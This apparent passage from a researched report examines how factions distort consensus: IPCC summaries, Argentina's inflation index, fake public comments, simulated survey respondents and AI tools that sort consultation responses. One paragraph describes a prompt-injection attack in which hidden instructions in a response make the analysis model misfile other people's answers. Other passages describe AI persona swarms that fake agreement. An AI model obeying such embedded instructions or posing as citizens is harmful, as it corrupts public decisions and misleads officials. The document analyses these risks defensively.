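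Navroz Dubash, Marc Fleurbaey and Sivan Kartha defended government approval of the text. According to SEI's *Political implications of data presentation*, a summary of their article, they argued that approval gives governments some ownership of the text, which sets the IPCC apart from many technical reports. They wanted scientists and governments to talk more and earlier. Ottmar Edenhofer, one of the co-chairs, and Jan Minx proposed that future reports present several perspectives on disputed policy questions, which might give governments less reason to delete material.

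The case for having governments approve the text is strongest on the basic science. The IPCC's 2021 summary called it "unequivocal" that human activity has warmed the atmosphere. The governments of oil-exporting countries had strong reasons to resist that sentence, but they took part in approving it and cannot easily disown it.

But approval binds governments only to the sentences that remain in the text, and they can later cite an omission as a finding. *The Global Politics of Scientific Consensus* (Hai, 2025) recounts how fossil-fuel producers got references to phasing out fossil fuels removed from the 2022 mitigation summary. At the climate talks in December 2023, the United Arab Emirates, which held the presidency, said there was "no science" behind demands for a phase-out, and a spokesperson said the country was simply quoting the science.

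Hai also examined 574 statements from six summaries and recorded which governments challenged or defended each. The main split was between older industrial countries and newer ones such as India. Small, vulnerable countries were mostly in the middle, often because they lacked the staff to intervene. On less certain findings, large polluters from both camps tended to agree more with each other, though Hai calls this result only suggestive. If it holds, agreement between governments that usually disagree is less reassuring when both gain from a weak statement.

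Governments with opposing interests all held the same veto over the Berlin summary, so no single faction controlled it. "Blocking" describes this better than "capture". But a faction with one reliable government on its side can still keep a finding out of the text that most people read.

### The Energy Department's five authors

In 2025, the US government instead commissioned a competing text. Shortly after the White House dismissed more than 400 scientists who were preparing the next National Climate Assessment, Energy Secretary Chris Wright picked five scientists to form a Climate Working Group. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration's climate skepticism effort violated federal law, judge rules* (2026), the group's July report questioned how serious global warming is. The journalist Lisa Friedman reports that the head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then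 cited the report to justify repealing the "endangerment finding", the scientific determination that underlies federal limits on greenhouse gases.

Within weeks, in September 2025, more than 85 scientists accused the report of errors and selective citation in a joint review. The same month, the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine concluded that the evidence of harm from greenhouse gases was beyond scientific dispute.

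Two advocacy groups, the Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists, challenged how the department had formed the group. They relied on the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which Judge Murphy later applied to the vaccine committee. The act also requires open meetings, but the five scientists had met at least 18 times in secret, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Trump DOE's Climate Skepticism Effort Violated Federal Law, Judge Rules*. The department disbanded the group, and the government eventually stopped contesting the violation.

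On 30 January 2026, Judge William Young ruled that the law had applied to the group all along. According to the Climate Litigation Database, he considered the harm from secrecy remedied because the government had since disclosed the records. He also dismissed the EPA from the case because he found no persuasive evidence that anyone outside the Energy Department had broken the law. He ruled on how the department had formed and run the group, and left the scientific dispute to scientists.

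Wright chose all five members of the panel himself and kept their meetings closed. A defender could say that a panel of sceptics restores the balance because mainstream assessments leave out dissent, but that would justify only adding sceptics to a mixed panel that meets in public. The group openly disputed the prevailing view, so it didn't pass off a factional view as scientific consensus, but it did give that view an official status that five scientists writing on their own would not have had.

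### Argentina's inflation figures

Argentina's national statistics institute, INDEC, was highly respected until January 2007, when the government intervened in its work on consumer prices. Senior professional staff lost their posts, and the published inflation rate soon looked suspiciously low. The intervention began in the last year of Néstor Kirchner's presidency and continued under his wife and successor, Cristina Fernández de Kirchner, until 2015. During a later dispute, an INDEC employee said in the Buenos Aires Herald's *Argentina’s INDEC head steps down amid controversy over new inflation index* that the government had stepped in because it disliked the figure for January 2007.

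In *Online and official price indexes*, Cavallo (2013) checked Argentina's official inflation rate without access to INDEC's data. From October 2007 to March 2011, he collected prices from the website of the largest supermarket in each of five Latin American countries. In Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela, his indexes came close to the official rates and followed their main movements. In Argentina, online inflation was nearly three times the official rate.

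One supermarket's website is a narrow sample that leaves out rents and bus fares, so a gap in Argentina alone would have proved little. The result is much more convincing because the same method matched the official figures in four other countries. An innocent explanation would have to involve something peculiar to Argentine supermarkets that also produced a gap in the government's favour year after year.

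In February 2011 the official annual inflation rate was about 10%, while most private estimates were between 20% and 30%. Errors of this size add up quickly. If prices rise by 25% a year and a pension rises by the official 10%, each year the pension's purchasing power falls to 1.10/1.25, or 88%, of what it was the year before. After four years the pension buys 40% less, although the government can say that pensions have kept up with inflation.

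The government then put pressure on the people who produced the other estimates. GlobalCapital's *ARGENTINA* reports that Guillermo Moreno, the commerce secretary, gave more than half a dozen consultancies 48 hours to explain their methods or face fines. INDEC, whose own figures were in doubt, reviewed its critics' answers. Checking private estimates can be legitimate, since careless ones can also mislead people, but the official index should have faced the same scrutiny.

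The International Monetary Fund, which was harder to intimidate, formally censured Argentina in February 2013 over the quality of its data. A year later the government introduced a new index. It put monthly inflation for January 2014 at 3.7%, more than three times the official rate a year earlier, according to Central Banking's *'Cornered' Argentina introduces new inflation index*.

A change of government did not immediately fix Argentina's inflation statistics. INDEC suspended the index in December 2015, which left the country without an official inflation rate for a time. *Serie completa de inflación de Argentina de 1943 a 2016* (Cavallo and Bertolotto, 2016) uses official figures up to 2007 and online prices after that. The IMF lifted its censure in November 2016.

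Suspicion returned in February 2026, when INDEC's head, Marco Lavagna, resigned. *In Argentina, inflation data row kindles fears of political meddling* (Miller, 2026) reports that the economy minister acknowledged disagreeing with Lavagna over the government's decision to delay an update to how INDEC calculates inflation. Delaying an update is much less serious than publishing a false figure, and a government may have honest reasons for it. But the timing of a change in method can also affect the published rate, and politicians seem to have decided the timing here despite the head statistician's objections.

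In August 2025, President Trump dismissed Erika McEntarfer, the US commissioner of labour statistics, hours after her bureau published weak employment figures, and claimed without evidence that they were rigged. The dismissal is not evidence that anyone altered later figures, and the bureau's next monthly report was also weak, with only 22,000 jobs added. To show manipulation, a critic would need something like Cavallo's result, a lasting gap between the official figures and a measure known to track unmanipulated ones.

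### How outsiders could tell

People learned of the deletions in Berlin because the full report kept the income data and the Center for American Progress could compare the final summary with a leaked draft. The IPCC also publishes its drafts, the comments on them and the authors' replies once a report is final. But readers have to know where to look in a report of 2,000 pages, so it mattered that delegates had removed the references.

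A longer text would not have helped in Argentina if the government had also falsified the price records behind the index. Cavallo's independent measurement worked because anyone can look up supermarket prices. Readers of the Energy Department's report could compare it with the work of rival bodies, including the IPCC and the National Academies, and see that its conclusions were unusual. But it took a lawsuit to reveal how the group that wrote it had worked.

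An automated summary of a public consultation could lack most of these checks if the operator kept the responses secret. Outsiders couldn't compare the summary with the responses, so a deletion like those in Berlin could go unnoticed. BetaKit could count words in the Canadian consultation only because the ministry had published the responses, and Geist could produce rival summaries only because he had the experts' reports.

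Independent measurement would still be possible but much weaker. A polling firm could ask a random sample of the public the same questions. If its results differed from the summary, the operator could reply, often correctly, that the people who answer consultations are not a random sample. The poll also could not show whether the operator had left out an objection that thousands of respondents had made.

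Secrecy would also make an informed complaint from an insider less likely. Stavins knew what governments had cut because he had helped write the draft and was in the room when they cut it. When a language model reads tens of thousands of responses and writes the only summary, perhaps no person will have read enough of them to notice what the summary leaves out.

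## Fabricated and simulated participants

A summary can reflect every response a government received and still misrepresent the public, because some of the respondents may not exist. A faction outside the government can invent participants, and the system's operator can exclude real ones or use a language model to simulate them.

### Why cheap identities defeat a count

Computer scientists call the invention of participants the Sybil problem, after a 1973 book about a woman diagnosed with multiple personalities. Douceur (2002) showed in *The Sybil Attack* that when members of a computer network know each other only through messages, one member can practically always pose as many unless a central authority vouches for identities.

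Suppose 10,000 people comment on a proposal and 70% of them support it. An opponent who adds 4,001 false comments changes the count from 7,000 in favour and 3,000 opposed to 7,000 in favour and 7,001 opposed. In general, if N people comment and a share p of them (more than half) is in favour, slightly more than (2p − 1)N false comments will reverse the majority. The difficulty of doing this depends on how many people comment, which is often very few, and on what each false identity costs, but not directly on the size of the population.

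Requiring agreement across groups does not solve the problem. In the town with the disputed bridge, only 12 of the 40 southerners approved of replacing it. If northerners could register 30 invented southerners who all approved, measured support among southerners would rise from 30% to 60%, and replacement would seem to have support on both banks.

### Net neutrality, 2017

The largest known case predates modern language models. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecommunications regulator, was preparing to repeal its net-neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites, or charging companies more for faster delivery. The FCC received more than 22 million comments on the plan. Arbel (2021), in *New York Attorney General*, reports that the state's investigators later found that nearly 18 million were fake.

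Broadband for America, a group funded by the industry, spent $4.2 million on a campaign that produced more than 8.5 million of the fake comments, or about 50 cents each. It hired lead generators, companies that were supposed to recruit real supporters with prizes such as gift cards. According to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021), the lead generators instead made up responses and signed them with real consumers' names. One lead generator took its names from a data breach. The investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies had direct knowledge of the fraud, and concluded that those companies had not broken New York law. Three of the lead generators agreed to pay $4.4 million.

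Even more fake comments supported keeping the rules. A 19-year-old student submitted 7.7 million of them using automated software, and another 1.6 million came from a source the investigators could not identify.

The FCC repealed the rules anyway, so the fake comments did not decide the outcome as votes would. The industry group's internal documents suggest that its campaign aimed to give the FCC's chairman, Ajit Pai, "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal. An official who has already made up his mind can use a large number of comments to make the decision look like a response to the public. The fake comments also buried roughly four million that were probably genuine, fewer than one in five of the total.

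### The emails to Southern California's air board

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. On 6 June 2025 its board voted seven to five to reject two rules meant to reduce sales of gas furnaces and water heaters. The rules would have set manufacturers a target of 30% zero-emission sales in 2027, rising to 90% by 2036, and charged them a fee on gas models. The district estimated that the rules would prevent nearly 2,500 premature deaths.

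Before the vote, the district had received more than 20,000 emails against the rules, while most items on its agenda attract fewer than ten comments. A Los Angeles Times investigation, republished by GovTech as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, traced the emails to CiviClick, a company that advertises itself as an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired CiviClick. He is a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of SoCalGas, the gas utility that campaigned against the rules. He did not answer the newspaper's questions about who had paid.

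The district's staff found that one email thanked the district's executive officer for opposing a rule his own agency had written. They also found that several messages came from a single CiviClick address but carried different people's names. The shared address alone does not prove forgery, since an advocacy platform might forward messages for people who had agreed to send them.

The staff then contacted 172 of the supposed senders. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that only five replied. Two confirmed that they had sent a letter and three knew nothing about it. The three denials are serious, but five replies are too few to show how many of the other letters were unauthorised. Even if the five were a random sample, the result would be consistent with anywhere from about 15% to 95% of the letters being unauthorised. The sample was probably not random, because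 people who are angry to find their names on a letter may be more likely to answer, and invented people cannot answer at all. The district said it could draw no definitive conclusion about the whole batch.

CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, says the company contacted more than half a million people from its database of advocates. If so, 20,000 messages would mean that at most about 4% of them took part, a believable rate for people already on a campaigning list. Clevinger has denied that CiviClick used AI in this campaign, though he confirmed that it sells AI tools for personalising messages. A Sierra Club adviser who had supported the rules said he was highly sceptical of the denial. No published evidence establishes whether the campaign used AI, so the phrase "20,000 AI-generated comments", which many later accounts use, is unproven.

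It is also unclear whether the emails changed the result. People inside the agency told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the board. Klink said they "made a massive difference in turning the tide", but he said so in a sponsored article, and a consultant has good reason to exaggerate his success. For the rules to win a majority, two of the seven opponents would have had to switch sides, and the board was under other pressure too. Klink counted almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups against the rules, and the top federal prosecutor in Los Angeles had threatened to sue the district. Legal Planet's *Why Did SoCal Air Regulators Reject Clean Air Rules?* (2025), written by a supporter of the rules who watched the meeting, quotes one opposing board member who wanted to leave the matter to the market and another who said constituents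 were "ready to run him out of town". If the second member was judging his constituents' mood partly from his inbox, the emails may have mattered a great deal to him, but his remark does not show whether he was.

Similar complaints have come from elsewhere. In North Carolina, two county commissioners replied to emails that CiviClick had helped produce in support of a gas pipeline, and learned that the supposed senders had not written them. *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) reports that San Francisco Bay Area regulators considering a rule to phase out gas water heaters received at least 85 letters raising concerns about it from a software company paid by the Bay Area Council, a business group. Chevron gave the council about $150,000 in the quarter when it was campaigning against the rule, but the council did not say what the money was for. In August 2026,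 New Mexico changed its comment portal after reports of fraudulent submissions supporting a data center's air permits, according to KSFR's *New Mexico environment department updates public comment portal following fraud reports* (2026).

### California's new law

Twenty-two state and local officials asked California's attorney general and four district attorneys to investigate the South Coast and Bay Area campaigns, according to CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign*. By mid-March 2026 nobody had opened a formal investigation of the South Coast emails.

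The legislature moved faster. State senator Christopher Cabaldon introduced SB 1159 in February, and the governor signed it on 30 September. LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026) records final votes of 74 to 0 in the Assembly and 37 to 0 in the Senate. GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026) reproduces the text, which provides that AI systems are not "persons" or "members of the public" under California's laws on open meetings, public records and rule-making. The law also forbids knowingly using AI to pretend that a human has submitted something to a government agency. People may still use AI to help with their own comments, as long as they do not send many more than an ordinary person would.

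The ban may not cover the case that inspired it. If Clevinger is right that CiviClick used no AI, even a letter the company sent without its supposed author's consent would fall outside the new offence, though it might break other laws. The ban would also not cover what the lead generators did in 2017, because they needed only a list of names. A ban on impersonating a member of the public by any means would have covered both.

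Agencies may also have trouble enforcing the law, which lets them use a "disclosure verification tool" to find out whether AI is present. *SB 1159* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, describes the tools that California already requires large AI providers to offer as detecting AI in audio, images and video, but public comments are mostly text. Detecting AI also would not be enough to identify fraud, because a disabled resident may use a chatbot to write a sincere letter and a fraudster can type a false one by hand.

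### Personas that act like independent citizens

Most fake participants so far have been crude, but in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) expect much better ones. They describe groups of AI agents that coordinate without human direction, join online communities, adopt their norms and create a false impression of agreement. The experiments they cite support narrower claims, for example that people have rated falsehoods written by AI as more human-like than those written by humans. Their claim that swarms can fabricate consensus efficiently is a forecast, and they say the eventual impact is not fixed.

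*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which concerns Africa, describes how someone might build such personas. A name, a profile picture, an accent, religious symbols and memories of past political events can together make an account appear to belong to a particular community. The paper cites simulations in which agents coordinate while behaving differently from one another. These suggest that a campaign could look spontaneous, but they cannot show whether real communities would accept the personas or how long moderators would take to notice them. The paper presents the infiltration of political groups as a plausible scenario, not an observed event.

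Still, the forecast deserves attention because AI could make fakes harder to catch. Staff in Southern California caught earlier ones by noticing a shared sending address and a letter that made no sense, but a language model can easily vary the wording of 20,000 letters and check each one for blunders. The Serbian Wikipedia's rule that voters must have had an account for three months would delay a swarm, but software can easily keep thousands of accounts mildly active for that long. Personas could also pose as members of opposing camps, argue about everything else and agree on the one claim their owner cares about. This synthetic consensus, the appearance of diverse agreement produced by accounts acting together, would be more persuasive than a pile of similar letters.

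### When the operator simulates the public

An operator can avoid fake respondents by simulating survey answers instead of asking people. It gives a language model a description of a person, such as a retired nurse in Ohio who votes Republican, asks the model to answer as she would, and repeats this for thousands of invented people. Simulated surveys are cheap and fast, and outsiders cannot flood them with false answers.

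Some tests of simulated participants are encouraging. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) gave a model transcripts of two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans and had it answer a standard social survey as each of them. The model matched people's answers 85% as well as they matched their own when they retook the survey two weeks later. For example, if people repeated 80% of their earlier answers, the model would get about 68% right.

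That method still begins with an interview of every participant. A larger test in 2025, *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins*, gave weaker results. Peng, Gui and colleagues built simulated copies of members of an American survey panel from detailed answers these people had given before. They then put new questions to both the people and their copies, in 19 studies with 164 measured outcomes. The average correlation between a person's answer and the copy's was about 0.2. On a question with that correlation, the copies' answers account for about 4% of the variation among real people. The copies did worst for people with less education, lower incomes or political views far from the centre.

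Simulated answers can have much more accurate averages than this and still vary too little. Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, had ChatGPT play a range of Americans and rate social and political groups on a scale from 0 to 100. Its average ratings were close to those in a large national survey, but its answers varied less than real people's. Peng and colleagues also found too little variation.

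This error could lead a consensus adjudicator to find agreement where the public is divided. Suppose half the public rates a policy at 20 and half at 80, while the simulated respondents all rate it between 45 and 55. Both groups average 50, but the simulated ratings would wrongly suggest that most people find the policy tolerable. If the model is also least accurate for poorer people and those with strong views, it is likely to miss some of the people most inclined to object.

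These tests used models that are now out of date. Newer ones may well be more accurate, but an operator could still influence the result. Bisbee and colleagues found that small changes in the wording of the prompt changed the distribution of answers, and that the same prompt gave significantly different results over three months. An operator could therefore try ten reasonable prompts, find that support for its policy ranges from 44% to 56%, and publish the highest figure without falsifying anything. It could also get different answers by switching to another model, and this might happen by accident when the model's supplier releases an update.

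Adding more simulated respondents does not correct a bias in the model that generates them. In a survey of 1,000 random respondents, chance alone typically moves a result near 50% by about 1.6 percentage points, and in a survey of a million, by only 0.05. But if the model overstates support by eight points, it will do so with a thousand simulated respondents or a million, so the larger survey only looks more precise. In this respect, a simulated public is like a Sybil attack by the operator, because one source produces all the responses.

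Pollsters also choose their wording, and few people now answer polls, but a rival pollster can put a better question to the same public, whose opinions do not depend on the first pollster. If a simulation's model is wrong about the public, rerunning the simulation will probably repeat the error. Simulations seem useful for trying out a draft questionnaire. Before anyone cites one as evidence of what people think, the operator should at least have fixed the model and prompt in advance and compared the results with a real survey on the same issue. That comparison will often be missing, because people are most tempted to use a simulation when nobody has yet asked the public.

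### The price of checking identities

The obvious defence against invented participants is to make each one prove that they exist. The South Coast district is considering this requirement for all comments, according to Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*. Planners interviewed for the article prefer light checks, such as asking for a ZIP code, because stricter ones may deter people who fear a data leak. But light checks would not have stopped the lead generators of 2017, who had real names and addresses. An effective check must require something that a fraudster cannot buy in bulk, such as an official identity document or a code sent by post to a home address.

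Stronger checks also keep out real people. Some residents lack suitable documents or a fixed address, and some have reason to fear their employer, landlord or the immigration authorities. California's open-meetings law for local bodies lets people comment under an alias. Two civil-liberties groups, Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition, opposed SB 1159 partly because officials could hardly tell human comments from artificial ones without prying into who had sent them.

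These losses can change the result. Suppose 500 real people support a proposal and 500 oppose it, and a new identity check deters 10% of the supporters but 30% of the opponents, because more of the opponents are tenants without papers. The count becomes 450 to 350, and measured support rises from 50% to 56% without any false comments. A faction in charge of a consultation could choose a check for this reason and truthfully describe it as protection against fraud.

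The First Amendment Coalition raised a more direct danger, that an agency could declare an inconvenient person to be an AI and leave their comment out of the record. The British health department had a similar power in its vaping consultation. Operators cannot count every submission, so somebody must have this power. Operators can make it harder to abuse by publishing how many submissions they rejected on each side and by what test, and by letting an outsider examine a random sample of the rejected submissions.

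Nader Afzalan, a planning researcher at Berkeley, suggests verifying people first and then letting them comment anonymously, which would ease the conflict between privacy and proof. If a separate body verified residents and gave each one a single-use code, the agency would know that every comment came from a different resident without knowing which one. Residents would have to trust that body not to record who received which code, and the process would still exclude people without documents.

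Even perfect verification would only establish that each participant is a real person, who might still be acting on a faction's instructions. It also wouldn't restore the effort that writing to an agency used to take, which Cabaldon argues showed officials how much an issue mattered to people. A British service called Objector now drafts objections to planning applications in minutes for residents who really do object, so a council can no longer tell from the number of letters how strongly the neighbourhood feels.

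Agencies could avoid much of this by treating comments as a source of arguments and facts, which are equally useful whether one person or 20,000 send them. To find out how many people hold a view, agencies could survey a random sample from a reliable list of residents, to which a faction could not add invented people. Mass submissions would then achieve very little, although whoever keeps the list and writes the questions would still influence the answer.

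## Government tools that sort public responses into themes

The British government runs several hundred consultations a year, some with more than 100,000 responses, and has built a tool called Consult to sort them into themes. A language model does most of the reading, but the officials responsible for the policy approve the list of themes. A faction that controlled those officials could use the choice of themes to change what the public seems to care about, even if every response were genuine, unaltered and correctly sorted.

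### How Consult works

The Incubator for AI, a technical team in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), developed Consult. The tool's public record, DSIT's *Consult*, describes how it worked in May 2025, when it used OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model added background to each consultation question and labelled each free-text answer as agreeing or disagreeing with the proposal. It listed the topics in each batch of answers, then combined the lists, removed duplicates and reworded any topic that took a side. In a consultation on advertising unhealthy food, one theme might be "freedom of choice".

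Because the themes are worded neutrally, one called "effect on local shops" could include both people who expect shops to gain and people who expect them to lose, so its size shows only how many raised the subject. To see which side people took, readers would also need the labels for agreement, which matched a senior adviser's judgement about 85% of the time in an early test.

The policy team then reviews the list and can add, edit or remove themes, a stage that the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) calls "Theme Sign Off". Once the team has approved the list, the model files every response under whichever themes fit. A dashboard shows how often each theme appears, and officials can open the responses counted under a theme and correct any that were misfiled.

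The policy team knows the subject and can spot a theme that the model got wrong or listed twice. But the team often works for the minister who made the proposal, and it chooses the categories used to sort criticism of that proposal. It may also miss things by accident. *Insights*, the Incubator for AI's summary of its own evaluations, reports that officials in the first live trial found signing off the themes "cognitively demanding".

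### One set of responses, three rankings

Suppose a council proposes closing the High Street to cars, and 100 residents each give one reason for their view. Of the 45 supporters, 24 want cleaner air and 21 want safer walking and cycling. Of the 55 opponents, 20 say shops would lose trade, 18 say disabled people could not get close enough to the shops, and 17 expect more traffic in side streets. The council can sort these reasons in at least three ways.

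| Theme list | Largest theme | Second-largest theme |
|---|---|---|
| All five reasons kept separate | Cleaner air (24) | Safer walking and cycling (21) |
| Two benefits merged | A healthier, safer street (45) | Loss of trade (20) |
| Three objections merged | Harm to residents and shops (55) | Cleaner air (24) |

Every response is in the right category under each list. With the second list, the council could report that the most common theme was a healthier, safer street, mentioned more than twice as often as any other, even though most respondents opposed the plan. The council could defend this list on practical grounds, because each objection needs a different remedy while the two benefits support the same design.

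Many consultations include a yes-or-no question, which would reveal the 55 opponents. The choice of themes matters most when the question is open-ended or when a summary gives respondents' reasons before the overall split.

Choosing which people to include in a percentage can have a similar effect. In 2025 the Independent Water Commission, which the government had asked to review water regulation in England and Wales, used Consult to help analyse its call for evidence. The call asked respondents to choose the outcome that mattered most to them, and 361 wrote in an answer under "other". The Independent Water Commission (2025) listed nationalisation as the top theme in these answers, at 19%. That is about 69 people, or 4% of the 1,616 who answered the question. Neither percentage measures support for nationalisation, because someone who chose a cleaner environment might also want public ownership.

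Four campaigns run by pressure groups also complicated the water review, supplying about 48,000 of its 50,114 responses. The commission combined campaign answers with the rest where the questions matched and described the others separately. For one question, a joint campaign supplied 24,340 answers and only 1,650 came through the ordinary route, so combining or separating them can determine which group's concerns come first. The commission explained its approach and said it had marked the questions where campaigns greatly increased the numbers.

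### The F1 score and the evaluations of Consult

Most published tests of Consult examine how it assigns responses to themes. In an early test that gave no credit for partly correct answers, Consult chose the same themes as a senior policy adviser 62% of the time. Two other advisers matched the senior adviser 70% to 73% of the time but matched each other only 62% of the time, so even people who know the subject often disagree about which themes fit a response.

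Later evaluations use the F1 score, which gives partial credit. Suppose a resident writes that closing the High Street would hurt shops and send traffic down side streets. A reviewer files the answer under both themes, but Consult files it only under loss of trade. Consult's precision, the share of its themes that the reviewer also chose, is 1 out of 1. Its recall, the share of the reviewer's themes that it found, is 1 out of 2. The F1 score combines them:

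F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5 = 0.67

The evaluators average this over all the responses, and a score of 1 means perfect agreement.

Consult's first live test was on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers, with just over 2,000 responses. Consult scored 0.76, according to the UK government's *Government-built “Humphrey” AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time*. The Incubator later tested it on the water review and on a consultation about disability benefits.

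| Consultation | F1, Consult and reviewers | F1, reviewers with each other | Responses reviewers left unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmetic procedures | 0.76 | Not measured | 60% |
| Water review | 0.79 and 0.82 | 0.74 | 64% to 69% |
| Disability benefits | 0.82 | 0.71 | 73% |

Consult sorted the water responses in about two hours for £240, and experts needed only 22 hours to check the results, according to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*. By comparison, manual analysis can take months and cost up to £100,000 per consultation, according to the Incubator for AI's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*.

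The same government announcement makes Consult look better than the evidence warrants. It reports that the tool agreed with at least one of two groups of reviewers almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time. This comparison favors Consult because the tool could match either group, while each group could match only the other. It is fairer to compare the 55% with the 64% to 69% of responses that reviewers left unchanged.

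Even that comparison favours Consult, because the reviewers saw its answers before giving their own. Someone who sees two plausible themes already ticked will often leave them unchanged, especially when working quickly. Reviewers in the benefits evaluation spent a median of 19 seconds on each response.

Another problem with the benefits evaluation is that the Incubator compares Consult's score from the second phase with the reviewers' agreement with each other from the first. Pairs of reviewers checked responses in the first phase, single reviewers checked more in the second, and experts gave further feedback on the themes in between. On a separate set of campaign responses, Consult scored only 0.46 and 0.42 against the two reviewers in the first phase, when they scored 0.48 against each other, but it scored 0.86 in the second. The Incubator found this encouraging, but so large a jump suggests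 that something other than the tool's accuracy had changed, perhaps the themes or the way reviewers worked. The scores from the two phases are therefore hard to compare, which makes it hard to assess the headline claim that Consult agrees with people better than they agree with each other.

Consult is probably good enough at sorting responses into themes for most purposes, and it will soon be used to sort many more of them. The UK government's *Innovation and prototyping* reports that the tool has been used on 38 live consultations in ten departments so far, and that the government plans to open it to all central departments from 2027, subject to further testing. Consult had a waiting list by July 2026, according to the UK government's *Consult* (2026). Local authorities are trying similar software. In one trial, a tool called PlanAI cut the analysis of planning responses from about 18.5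 hours to 16 minutes, according to *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026), from the ministry for housing and local government (MHCLG).

### The Transport Department's blind tests

The Department for Transport and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, built a separate Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT). It has analysed 200,000 responses containing more than eight million words. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) estimates that the tool saves 50% to 70% of the cost of a medium-sized consultation.

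CAT runs Google's Gemini models over the responses several times, shuffling the order, and merges the results into one list of themes. It also looks for rare points that could matter for policy, which the department calls "golden insights". Officials read a random sample of responses and revise the list. They must justify each theme on the final version with a comment. The models then vote on which themes each response contains.

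The department tested CAT in two ways. In the blind tests, people and the tool analysed the same responses without seeing each other's work. In the non-blind tests, which used live consultations, officials started from CAT's output and changed what they disagreed with. CAT found 75% of the themes in the blind tests and 90% in the non-blind tests. Its F1 score for sorting responses into themes was 0.75 and 0.93 respectively. In the non-blind tests, officials saw CAT's answers first, which probably explains part of the difference, but the tests also used different questions, and the department had improved the tool before some of the live consultations.

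In the blind comparison of themes, CAT missed 41 of the 165 themes that people had identified, and half of the themes it proposed matched nothing on their lists. The department says people may have overlooked these extra themes or thought them minor, or the model may have invented them, but it did not check which. It also found no study comparing the themes that two human teams had independently drawn from the same responses. So nobody knows how much two honest teams would differ, which makes a dishonest list harder to recognise.

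CAT sometimes agreed with people less than people agreed with each other. When two of the department's researchers separately sorted 50 answers to one question into themes, their agreement was 0.77 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. CAT's agreement with the researchers was 0.60. On most of the other questions, CAT did slightly better than the human comparison, but many of those comparisons relied on crowd workers recruited online.

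The sample that officials read protects against some omissions. For a consultation with 5,000 responses and 15 themes, each mentioned by at least 5% of people, officials should read about 120 responses under the department's model to be 95% confident of seeing every theme. But a concern raised by only 1% of people, or 50 of them, has about a 30% chance (0.99^120) of not appearing in that sample. If the tool's search for rare points also missed it, officials might never know about it.

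The department also compared CAT's accuracy by age, disability, education, ethnicity, gender and language, using 3,612 answers to three questions, and found no consistent disadvantage for any group. The participants came from an online research panel, and only seven had no formal qualifications and only 11 were aged 70 or over. The comparison covered how CAT assigned answers to themes, not how it created them. Consult's evaluation found F1 scores of 0.819 for people with a disability or health condition and 0.815 for those without.

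### When officials share or choose the bias

These tests mostly use the judgement of officials or researchers as the right answer. If the council in the High Street example approved the second list to make its plan look popular, its reviewers would use that list too. Consult could then score a perfect 1.0, which would show that it had followed the council's instructions but not whether the council had chosen them fairly.

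A bias that officials share without noticing would be just as hard to detect. If both the reviewers and the model treated angry letters about a benefit cut as having no substantive content, their agreement would rise as more people wrote such letters.

The benefits evaluation let reviewers tick "None of the above" when a response made a real point but fitted no theme, which is a useful check on the themes themselves. Reviewers ticked it for 4.5% of responses, and the rate was almost the same for disabled and non-disabled people. If the team had deleted a very common theme, the overall rate would probably have been higher. But the check would not detect merged themes, since a response about access for disabled people would still fit under "harm to residents and shops".

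CAT's instructions also allow reviewers to remove themes "deemed unimportant from a policy perspective". Removing some themes, such as complaints about a broken web form, will be sensible. But officials may also consider a demand unimportant because the government has already ruled it out, and removing it would make the government's position look uncontested. Nothing in these evaluations suggests that a British team has done this to mislead anyone, but the instruction would give a team that wanted to do so an acceptable reason to record.

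The department's guidance on writing up consultations makes the list of themes even more important. It sensibly recommends phrases such as "a dominant view was" over exact percentages, because respondents are not a representative sample. But which view is dominant can depend on how the team has divided the themes. CAT's confidence intervals don't account for this, because they show only how much a theme's share might vary with a different set of responses.

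A better test would change who approves the themes. The department and a group opposed to its plan could each draw up a list of themes from the same responses, and the same model could sort the responses into each list. If the rankings barely differed, readers could be more confident in the official one. Consult's code is public and cheap to run, so the main obstacle would be access to the responses.

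Respondents may also be able to manipulate the tool by hiding instructions to the language model in their answers, such as an instruction to file other people's answers under a particular theme. A successful attack could give one person as much influence as thousands of fake comments. The Transport Department says it is testing for such attacks.

### American agencies and the duty to consider comments

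The Administrative Procedure Act usually requires US federal agencies to invite public comments on a proposed rule. Agencies must consider the comments and respond to significant points, and a court can strike down a rule if they don't. *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (Lee, 2026) reports that the CDC uses a generative AI tool to judge whether each comment supports, opposes or is neutral about a rule. It also reports, citing the US Department of Transportation's plans for AI, that the department uses AI agents to categorise comments and detect their sentiment.

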